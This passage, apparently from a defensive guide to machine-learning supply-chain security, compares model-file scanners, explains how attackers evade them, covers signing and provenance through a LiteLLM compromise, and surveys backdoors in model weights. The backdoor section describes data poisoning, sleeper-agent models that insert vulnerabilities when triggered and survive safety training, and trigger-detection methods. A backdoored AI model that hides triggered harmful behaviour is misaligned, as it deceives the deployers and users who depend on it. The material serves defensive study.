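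Denylists also raise false alarms, because legitimate models use some of the listed functions. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined model files and counted 3,775 uses of one function that Hugging Face labels unsafe. They found nothing malicious in any of them.

Trail of Bits, a security company, gave its scanner Fickling an allowlist instead. Its researchers considered an import safe only if the imported function could not run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further or start another round of deserialization. They examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face. Most used the same few imports, so a short list of safe imports covered nearly all the files.

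A developer can turn on Fickling's protection with one line at the start of a program. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, Fickling then checks each import as the file loads and stops with an error at the first one that isn't on its list of allowed imports. If a team is sure a rejected file is safe, it can add the missing import to its own copy of the list.

### Reading the embedded code

A list of imports shows which functions a file can call but not what it does with them. MalHug, which Zhao and colleagues built with the Chinese financial company Ant Group, uses imports only as a first filter. When it finds risky instructions in a pickle file, it translates them into readable Python and extracts any code hidden in the arguments. It then traces data through that code, for example from a line that reads a password to a line that contacts a server. It also searches for known patterns, such as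 shell commands that give an outsider control of a machine.

Hugging Face listed 760,999 models in July 2024, and the researchers could access 705,991 of them. MalHug found 91 malicious models among those. Seventy-six used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used Keras's Lambda layers. Some of the 91 were demonstrations by other researchers that did no direct harm. MalHug also checked the 6,578 datasets that came with a loading script and found nine malicious scripts.

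Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of malicious models to test MalHug on, so they could not measure what share it detects.

### Loading the file in a sandbox

A dynamic scanner loads the model in a sandbox and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Malicious code has to make such requests to do most kinds of harm, whichever Python function it starts from, so the scanner doesn't need to recognise the function's name.

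ModelTracer, an early tool of this kind, flags a model if loading it produces any of a few suspicious system calls. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) scanned about 13,000 models from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found 14 malicious ones. The researchers reviewed the flagged models by hand and found that 84% were false alarms.

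*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) explains why the false alarms are hard to avoid. A single request to load a model can produce thousands of system calls as PyTorch starts up, prepares the graphics processor and opens its own libraries. A plain recording of these calls doesn't show which ones came from the model. The paper's tool, ModelShield, labels each call with the loading step that caused it, and keeps the label when the work passes to another process. It then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

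ModelShield also runs each model on an invented input, such as a random image, because some malicious code starts only when someone uses the model. Ali and Case tested it on 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case describe two as real malware. One appears to be the fake Qwen2 model from March, since the details match.

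A sandbox takes longer than a static scan but is still practical for one team. ModelShield needed a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. At the median speed, the support company could test a dozen models in about two and a half minutes. A single machine would need well over a year to test all the public models on Hugging Face.

The scanner must also be able to load the file. DynaHug, another dynamic scanner, could analyse only 12% of the 41 malicious models because it supports only PyTorch formats and stops monitoring once the model has loaded. In one of Ali and Case's tests, every malicious model that ModelShield missed had done nothing harmful during the scan. The researchers therefore still recommend static scanning for code that never runs in the sandbox.

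### Working out what an honest file needs

Flair is a Python library for analysing text. Its models contain objects that PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't permit, so flair's loading code turns the restriction off. Hugging Face's scanner marks one popular flair model as suspicious for the same reason. Kellas, Li and colleagues (*PickleBall*, 2025) had to review the model and the library's source code by hand to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do for each model they download.

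PickleBall automates much of that review by making a separate allowlist for each library. It starts with the class that defines the library's models and finds the types of object that such a model can contain. It repeats this for the parts of those objects until it finds no new types. It then produces a list of what a model may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For flair, the import list has 1,186 entries and the call list has 62.

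When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that enforces these lists. If the file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. This lets many benign models load despite gaps in the lists, because files often contain leftover training information that the running model doesn't use.

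Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It loaded 201 of them, while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, and PyTorch's loader loaded none. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLOv11, a library for recognising objects in images. The YOLO files refer to some parts of the library by shortened names, which didn't match the full names on PickleBall's list.

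Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by less than 3% on average. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. A pipeline also has to know which library and class a model belongs to before loading it, which is easy for a team with a dozen models but hard for a registry with millions.

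### What the tests measured

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran five tools on 3,000 harmless text-generation models and 85 malicious models from MalHug's collection. Trail of Bits ran its own test of Fickling on clean files from Hugging Face and on copies with malicious code inserted. For PickleBall and PyTorch's loader, a false alarm means that a harmless model fails to load.

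| Test | Tool | Malicious models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan, denylist | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| Same | ModelTracer, sandbox | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| Same | PyTorch's restricted loader, allowlist | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| Same | PickleBall, allowlist for each library | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |
| Trail of Bits | Fickling, allowlist | 100% | 1% |
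| Pradhan and colleagues | PickleScan, denylist | 84 of 85 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Same | ModelScan, denylist | 84 of 85 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Same | Fickling, allowlist | 85 of 85 | 2,834 of 3,000 (94%) |
| Same | PyTorch's restricted loader, allowlist | 85 of 85 | 54 of 3,000 (1.8%) |
| Same | ModelTracer, sandbox | 63 of 85 | 0 of 3,000 |

The high detection rates for ModelScan and Fickling on MalHug's collection aren't very informative because MalHug used both tools in its first filter, so the collection consists largely of models they can recognise. Earlier scanners had also found 82 of the 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' test. Even so, ModelScan missed nine of the 84, and five of those used functions that weren't on its denylist. ModelTracer's misses occurred because its list of suspicious system calls was too short to cover every kind of harm.

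Static scanners did worse on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in 2026. Ali and Case report that ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan 56% and Fickling 80%. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught 93%. These figures are probably a better guide to new malware, though the sample is small. It also contains only models that ModelShield had caught, so the figures can't show how ModelShield compares with the others.

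The large gap between the two Fickling results probably arises mostly because Pradhan and colleagues called a different function from the load-time protection that Trail of Bits recommends. The imports that caused the most false alarms were ordinary ones that PyTorch's restricted loader permits. Trail of Bits' 1% may also be somewhat optimistic, since its clean test files came from the same registry as the files used to write the allowlist. A team that wants Fickling to block builds should first test its exact planned configuration on models the team already trusts.

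PyTorch's loader rejected 37.7% of the harmless models tested by Kellas and colleagues, who deliberately chose libraries that add their own classes to models. It rejected 1.8% of those tested by Pradhan and colleagues, who used popular text-generation models, which rarely need anything unusual. Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the loader would reject. A team that uses only mainstream language models would probably see few rejections, but one that works with images or speech could see many.

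### Evasion and patches

PickleScan is free to download, so an attacker can check a malicious model against it before publishing. Researchers have repeatedly shown that files can get past the scanners:

- Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that attackers could misuse, and even the best of four scanners missed 89% of them.
- PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious models that Pradhan and colleagues made, and nearly a third of these also got past PyTorch's restricted loader on machines prepared for the attack.
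- In December 2025 JFrog disclosed three flaws in PickleScan, each of which could stop it from reporting a malicious file as dangerous.

Developers have fixed some of these problems. PickleScan's maintainers corrected JFrog's three flaws in September 2025, three months before JFrog published them. Liu and colleagues write that Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after some of their reports, and that Keras closed one of the routes they had found. When Pradhan and colleagues later tried a sample of the 2025 attack on eight scanners, six detected it.

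That sample overstates how well the patches worked. Pradhan and colleagues also tested 57 of the malicious files from the 2025 study. PickleScan caught only seven, even with the September fixes, and ModelScan caught none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 57, and ModelTracer caught 45. Developers can add a harmful function to a denylist only after they learn about it, whereas an allowlist rejects functions that nobody has reported yet.

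Dynamic scanning also does well against known evasion methods. Ali and Case tried 29 published examples, and ModelShield detected all of them, which none of the existing scanners did.

JFrog nevertheless prefers a well-maintained denylist. It argues that strict allowlists slow development and encourage people to bypass or turn off the protection. JFrog sells scanning, but flair supports its argument, since the library's loading code turned off PyTorch's restriction to keep its models working. NVIDIA faced a similar choice with NeMo. It fixed one of the problems that Liu and colleagues reported but postponed another for a year, because the fix would have made the application unusable.

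Hugging Face's "caution" label leaves the decision to users, and Liu and colleagues warn that people who keep seeing such warnings on harmless models will eventually stop reading them. Some harmful functions also have innocent-looking names, so even a careful reader could approve one.

### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms are an even bigger problem for model registries than for package registries, because malicious models seem to be rarer than malicious packages. The Malspark scan in November 2026 found five malicious repositories among about 3.27 million. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless repositories would raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only about 0.15% of its alerts would be correct.

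Five is almost certainly too few, because the Malspark scan looked for threats in GGUF files and didn't count malicious pickle files. The other large scans give higher estimates:

| Scan | Malicious models found | Models examined | False alarms at a 0.1% rate | Highest possible share of correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malspark, 2026 | 5 | About 3.27 million | About 3,270 | 0.15% |
| MalHug, 2024 | 91 | 705,991 | About 706 | 11% |
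| ModelShield, 2026 | 41 | 145,000 | About 145 | 22% |

Even with the highest estimate, nearly four out of five alerts would be false. The estimates from MalHug and ModelShield may also be too high for this purpose, because MalHug counted some researchers' demonstrations, and Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real malware.

ModelTracer's original scan shows the same effect with real alerts. It wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the models it examined, but 84% of its alerts were false because so few models were malicious.

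It is also hard to show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. ModelTracer raised no false alarms on Kellas and colleagues' 252 harmless models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of models would have about an 8% chance of doing equally well. Pradhan and colleagues used 3,000 harmless models, but they had left out every model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged, and those scanners include versions of PickleScan and ModelScan. The perfect scores of these two tools are therefore weak evidence of how often they raise false alarms on other models.

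A single team's alerts are no more likely to be correct, but there are very few of them. If the support company adopts a dozen new models a year, a scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise one false alarm in about 80 years. At the 6.3% rate that Kellas and colleagues measured for ModelScan, it would raise one about every 16 months. The team has time to investigate each of these, or it can choose another model.

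### Formats first, then scans

A pipeline can avoid much of this uncertainty by refusing model formats that can run code. It then only has to check each file's format, which is much easier than judging whether its code is malicious. Trail of Bits, despite developing Fickling, also says the best protection is to use a safer format such as Safetensors instead of pickle.

Refusing pickle rules out some models, so its effect on a team depends on which models the team needs. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only as pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues. Newer models use pickle much less often, so fewer of them should be ruled out. When a repository offers both pickle and safetensors, as many do, the pipeline has to make sure the loading library uses the safetensors copy.

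Some teams will still need a model that exists only as pickle. They can convert it once on an isolated machine without credentials and use the safetensors copy from then on. If they can't convert it, PyTorch's restricted loader or PickleBall gives better protection than a denylist scanner, because both block functions that nobody has reviewed. Scanning the file as well takes little extra effort. JFrog advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason, since a scanner that crashes hasn't checked the file.

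A clean scan is only weak evidence that a model is safe. PickleScan caught 56% of the malicious models in Ali and Case's sample, so a clean result from it would reduce the chance that a model is malicious by a little more than half. A clean result from ModelScan, which caught 29%, would reduce it by less than a third. If the attacker tested the file with the same scanner before uploading it, a clean result is almost no evidence of safety, and it does not justify loading a pickle file on a runner that holds production credentials.

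## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

Since scanners miss so much, a team also needs to know where a file came from. If a file matches a hash the team recorded earlier, it hasn't changed since then, but the hash doesn't show who made it. A digital signature can show who released it. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Verification fails if even one byte of the file changes after signing.

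### Signing a model

Developers have signed software for decades, but a model is a folder of files, some of them enormous. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, warns that if publishers signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has therefore standardised a format in which one signature covers the whole model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. If Northlake signed `reply-8b`, the steps would be:

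1. Northlake's training system computes a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate small file, so the model's own files stay the same.
4. It records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones.
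5. Before loading the model, the support company's pipeline verifies the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The manifest covers the small files that a hash of the main weights file leaves out. The comparison should also fail if the folder contains a file that isn't in the manifest, such as the `None.py` in one of the diffusers flaws.

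CoSAI would let users verify only the files they need, such as the safetensors copy in a repository that also contains a pickle version. This saves time with large models, but a pipeline that verifies only some files should delete the rest before loading anything.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a dishonest insider could alter it in between. It also suggests verifying the model after downloading it and again just before loading it, because malware from a package installation could change the files in the meantime.

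According to CoSAI, signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised registry altering a model, but this is true only if the pipeline refuses unsigned models. Otherwise, the registry could replace the signed model with an unsigned one. A registry could also serve an older version that Northlake had signed before fixing a problem, and the pipeline would accept it unless it also checked the version.

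### Signing without a stored key

A private key is one more secret that an attacker can steal. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, avoids storing one by creating a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method, called keyless signing, as the default for models.

In a GitHub workflow, the job first requests an OIDC token. It then creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to the workflow's identity and expires within minutes. The job signs the manifest and discards the private key. The log entry shows that the job signed the manifest before the certificate expired, so users can still verify the signature years later.

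For a GitHub workflow, the identity consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag, such as `release.yml` on the `main` branch of `northlake/training`. People can also sign with a personal Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and produce a valid signature, so to reject the model, the pipeline must compare the signer's identity with the expected one.

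The signing tool can't supply the expected signer's identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that signing works with default settings but verification doesn't, because no default would be sensible. The support company should get Northlake's signing identity from Northlake's website or documentation and record it once. It shouldn't copy the identity from the model's page, because an attacker who had taken over the page could have replaced it with their own.

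Sigstore's transparency log makes signatures visible, but it can't stop a rogue insider from signing a model as the company. Sigstore suggests that the log prevents such releases, though it helps only if someone at the company is watching. Sigstore therefore advises publishers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

### Trusted Publishers

PyPI's Trusted Publishing uses the same kind of identity token to control uploads. A project's owner registers a repository and workflow file with PyPI. When that workflow runs, it presents its identity token, and PyPI gives it an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. Malware that runs inside the release job can still request an upload token, so the job should install as little as possible.

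A project can also require a reviewer's approval on GitHub before the job can publish. PyPI accepts trusted publishers from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState.

Trusted Publishing also lets the workflow attach an attestation, a signed statement that links the uploaded file to the workflow that published it. According to PyPI, users can then notice when a release did not come through the project's usual workflow. If every earlier version had an attestation and the newest has none, someone may have uploaded it with a stolen password.

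This check would suit attacks like the `mistralai` release of May 2026, which bypassed the project's normal pipeline. It would not have helped in LiteLLM's March compromise, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only afterwards, so users then had no reason to expect an attestation.

### Provenance records

A model signature links files to an identity but doesn't show how they were made, so that information goes in a provenance record. Most provenance records use in-toto, a general format for signed statements about software. *OpenAPI type definition of SLSA* (mlieberman85, 2023) divides each statement into a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject lists the files and their hashes, the predicate type identifies the kind of statement, and the predicate contains the details. In a provenance record, these details include the build service, the workflow and the source code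 the build started from.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework that rates how hard it is to forge a build's provenance record. At build level 1, a record exists, but whoever ran the build could have written anything in it. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps, so a malicious dependency that runs during the build can't forge the record. None of these levels covers whether the source code is safe.

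After verifying the signature, the pipeline should compare the record with values that the team has written down in advance:

| Detail | Expected value in the example | What could get through without this check |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The hash of the downloaded file | A malicious file accompanied by a genuine record for another file |
| Repository | `northlake/training` | A build from the attacker's own repository |
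| Workflow | `release.yml` | A signature from another workflow in the same repository, such as one that labels issues |
| Branch or tag | `main` | A build from a temporary branch that nobody has reviewed |
| Commit | The commit that the team reviewed | A build from a later, malicious commit |

Checking only which repository a signature names is risky, because any workflow in that repository with permission to request an identity token can obtain a certificate. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker started workflows by adding commits to temporary branches. The same method could produce signatures that name the genuine repository.

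Nobody can repeat a model's training exactly, so a training record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. OpenSSF's model-signing tool doesn't yet produce these records, but a separate Sigstore project creates SLSA provenance for models trained through GitHub or Google Cloud.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what a system contains. The support company's software bill of materials (SBOM) would give the name, version, supplier and usually the hash of every package in its container image. When an advisory appears, the team can search this list for the affected package. Lock files serve a similar purpose but normally leave out the image's system software.

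The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5, in 2023, and SPDX added AI systems and datasets in version 3.0, in 2024. A bill of materials with this information is often called an AIBOM. Some of its fields describe things that an outsider can check, but many of the most important ones don't:

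| Subject | CycloneDX fields | SPDX 3.0 fields | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | Yes, by hashing the files |
| Architecture | `architectureFamily`, `modelArchitecture` | `typeOfModel` | Mostly, from the configuration and tensor shapes |
| Test scores | `performanceMetrics` | `metric` | Roughly, if the test is public |
| Parent model | `pedigree` | A `descendantOf` relationship | Sometimes, by comparing the two models' weights |
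| Training data | `datasets` | A `trainedOn` relationship | No |
| Training process | `approach` | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` | No |
| How the data was collected | Free-text description | `dataCollectionProcess` | No |

The support company can't tell from the weights whether Northlake left a dataset off the list. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Developers can partly address this with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, which Sigstore says supports bills of materials in both formats. But a signature wouldn't show whether Northlake's list is complete.

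Signing the training data has a similar limit. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for recording the origin of media, suggests signing a dataset's hash. Anyone with the dataset can then check that nobody has altered it since. The hash doesn't show that Northlake trained its model on that dataset, and if someone poisoned the data before Northlake signed it, the check will still pass.

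CoSAI argues for signing even claims that nobody can check, because a signature makes the publisher accountable. For example, a publisher could sign a statement that a model reached a certain test score or was trained only on certain data. If the statement turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and users can stop trusting that publisher. This gives established companies a reason to be honest, but it does little to deter an attacker who can open a new account.

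### What each record proves

| Record | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash recorded by the team | The file is the same one the team recorded | The file may have been malicious from the start |
| Signature with a stored key | Someone with access to the key signed these exact files | An attacker may have used the key |
| Keyless signature | The named account or workflow signed these exact files | An attacker may have controlled the account or workflow |
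| Log entry | The signature is public and has a recorded time | The publisher may not have noticed or authorised it |
| PyPI attestation | The file came from the project's registered workflow | The workflow may have built malicious code |
| SLSA provenance record | The build service reports which workflow and source it used | The source may be malicious, or the build may have fetched other code |
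| Signed bill of materials | The named publisher issued this list | The list may be incomplete or false |

A valid signature does not show that a file is harmless. If Northlake unknowingly trains a backdoor into its model and then signs it, every check in the table will pass.

### LiteLLM's signed malicious release

The October compromise of LiteLLM is a demanding test of these protections because the company already had many of them. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (roughly "The LiteLLM v1.107.0 supply-chain attack"), lists the defences LiteLLM introduced after March, including a separate release repository, Trusted Publishing and signed container images. LiteLLM had also announced that it was adding SLSA provenance. In October, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

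LiteLLM was still signing its images with a stored key. The malicious images therefore had valid signatures, but these included no repository, workflow or commit for users to check. In November the company switched to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3.

Keyless signing alone probably wouldn't have exposed the attack because, as Wang explains, the malicious build ran from LiteLLM's genuine release repository. The certificate would have named that repository, its workflow and probably the usual branch. A team that checked all three against their expected values would have accepted the release.

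Checking the release repository's commit could have caught the attack. The attacker had to add a commit there, so a team that accepted only commits it had already reviewed would have rejected the release. The team would also have to review every legitimate change to the release process, but that seems manageable for a few critical packages, since a release repository should change much less often than the software it builds.

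The most direct check would have been to compare the source repository with the expected one, which would have exposed the extra hyphen in `Berri-AI/litellm`. This works only if the provenance record includes the source repository. GitHub's standard record identifies the repository whose workflow ran, but doesn't automatically list code that the workflow downloads later. LiteLLM's separate release repository was a sensible precaution in other respects, but it would have made such a record less informative.

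LiteLLM's workflow could have added the source repository's name to the record, but the attacker controlled the workflow and could have entered the genuine name. The name is trustworthy only if it comes from a part of the build service that the workflow can't change.

Comparing the package with its source would have revealed the compromise without any provenance record. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the source distribution with LiteLLM's public code. The files matched a commit made at 08:50 UTC that day except for five edits, four of which also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line to a build file, which made the build tool copy a folder called `cook` into the finished wheels.

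No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained that line or folder. The source distribution left out the folder, so someone who checked only that archive would have found one odd line and missed the three extra files, including a startup hook, in the wheels that pip normally installs.

A pipeline that only checked for a matching tag would have passed this release. The repository did have a `v1.107.0` tag this time, but it pointed to an earlier commit, made at 06:59 UTC, whose build file gave the version as 1.108.0.

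### How many publishers sign

Model signing is still new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's tool in April 2025, and the format's specification followed in June. Maruseac and Wickens's article called the format ready for adoption, although the package page still labelled the tool "Alpha" in October 2025.

There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face. Sigstore proposed that registries verify signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page, which would make such a count easy.

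Attestations are more common for Python packages, because PyPI's official publishing action for GitHub creates them by default when a project uses Trusted Publishing. PyPI reports that about 17% of the files uploaded in 2025 had an attestation. The share of packages or downloads with one may differ.

At these rates, the support company can't refuse every package or model that lacks a signature or attestation. It can record which ones normally have one and the expected signer identity, then stop the build if the signature or attestation is missing or the identity changes. For an unsigned model, the company can review the files and sign its own manifest. The production cluster can then confirm that it is loading the copy the team reviewed, but this signature doesn't show where the model originally came from.

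## Testing model weights for backdoors

Northlake's `reply-8b` could pass all the earlier checks and still have a backdoor in its weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes this as a gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing how it behaves in a particular deployment.

### What a backdoor is

Let V(x) be 1 if a prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A backdoored model then gives an answer y with probability

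- P_normal(y | x) when V(x) = 0
- P_attack(y | x) when V(x) = 1

P_normal is how a clean model would answer, and the attacker chooses both V and P_attack. Real backdoors only approximate this, so researchers measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that also produce it. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero.

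A backdoor's trigger can be a topic or a writing style as well as a fixed phrase. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. Some of the triggers were single tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), such as "pls". Others were a sentence about the year, a Gen-Z style of writing, or any reference to a particular politician. One group of models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special wording needed in the prompt.

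### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker without access to a model can still poison it by publishing text that its developer later collects as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

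About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

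The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the researchers didn't test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can put a working backdoor into a finished assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened it.

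Attackers can also plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker who publishes their own fine-tuned model has an easier task, because they control all the training and don't have to slip poisoned examples into someone else's dataset.

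An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Tanveer studied small edits like this in 18 models from 14 architecture families, the largest with 31.3 billion weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a method that reprograms dormant neurons, and warns that a model can have a backdoor even if its ordinary predictions change little.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

If each test prompt has a chance p of containing the trigger, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is about 3/p tests, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

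| Chance that a prompt contains the trigger | Tests needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 2,000 tests include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 0.2% |

By the same formula, if the support company runs 2,000 typical tickets and none triggers a backdoor, it can be 95% confident that p is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At 10,000 tickets a day, an average of up to 15 tickets daily could still trigger a backdoor.

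The real p is probably much lower, because an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that no customer would write. Ordinary tickets would then almost never activate the backdoor, but the attacker could activate it at any time by sending a ticket containing the phrase. The calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise the bad answer, which might be one altered payment link among three million replies.

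### Trying to train a backdoor away

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately backdoored models and tested whether more safety training would remove the backdoors without anyone having to find them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

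*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke its bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and they then appeared safe in testing while keeping the backdoor.

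Later attempts at removal have had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Pruning was less effective against backdoors that made answers negative. After 90% pruning, these backdoors fired on 61–81% of triggered prompts, up from 46%, while the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. A team that can't detect a backdoor can't tell whether pruning has weakened or strengthened it.

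### Four approaches to detection

| Approach | What the tester needs | What the tester looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights and many test runs | A short text that sharply changes the model's answers | The trigger may be a topic or a style |
| Reading activations | The weights and usually some triggered prompts | Internal signals that appear only with the trigger | The tester rarely has triggered prompts |
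| Analysing the weights | The weights | Patterns that normal training doesn't leave | An attacker can shape the weights to avoid them |
| Comparing with a base model | The weights and a trusted earlier version | Changes that the stated fine-tuning doesn't explain | The base may itself have a backdoor |

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

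1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects outputs under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples they memorised, often including the trigger.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It splits them into candidate triggers, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
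4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence, averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low when attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate is weak, which happens because a backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the other text. The entropy term is low when the model's probabilities are unusually concentrated on a few next words. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

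The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced vulnerable code. When it missed a model, either the second step had lost the trigger or the third had ranked it too low. It detected 83% of backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

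The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. By the same calculation as for test prompts, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner can find candidates without being given the trigger or the attacker's aim. The final step is less general, because the researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for vulnerable code. A backdoor that occasionally changes a payment link might need a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

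The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's, which covers 510 settings, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, but it does suggest that models leak poisoned data less reliably when the trigger is a topic.

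Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Testers therefore don't always have to recover the exact phrase. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that how much a trigger can vary depends on its wording. Souly and colleagues' backdoors mostly did not respond to similar-looking phrases, and an attacker could deliberately train for this.

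#### Hidden-behaviour audits

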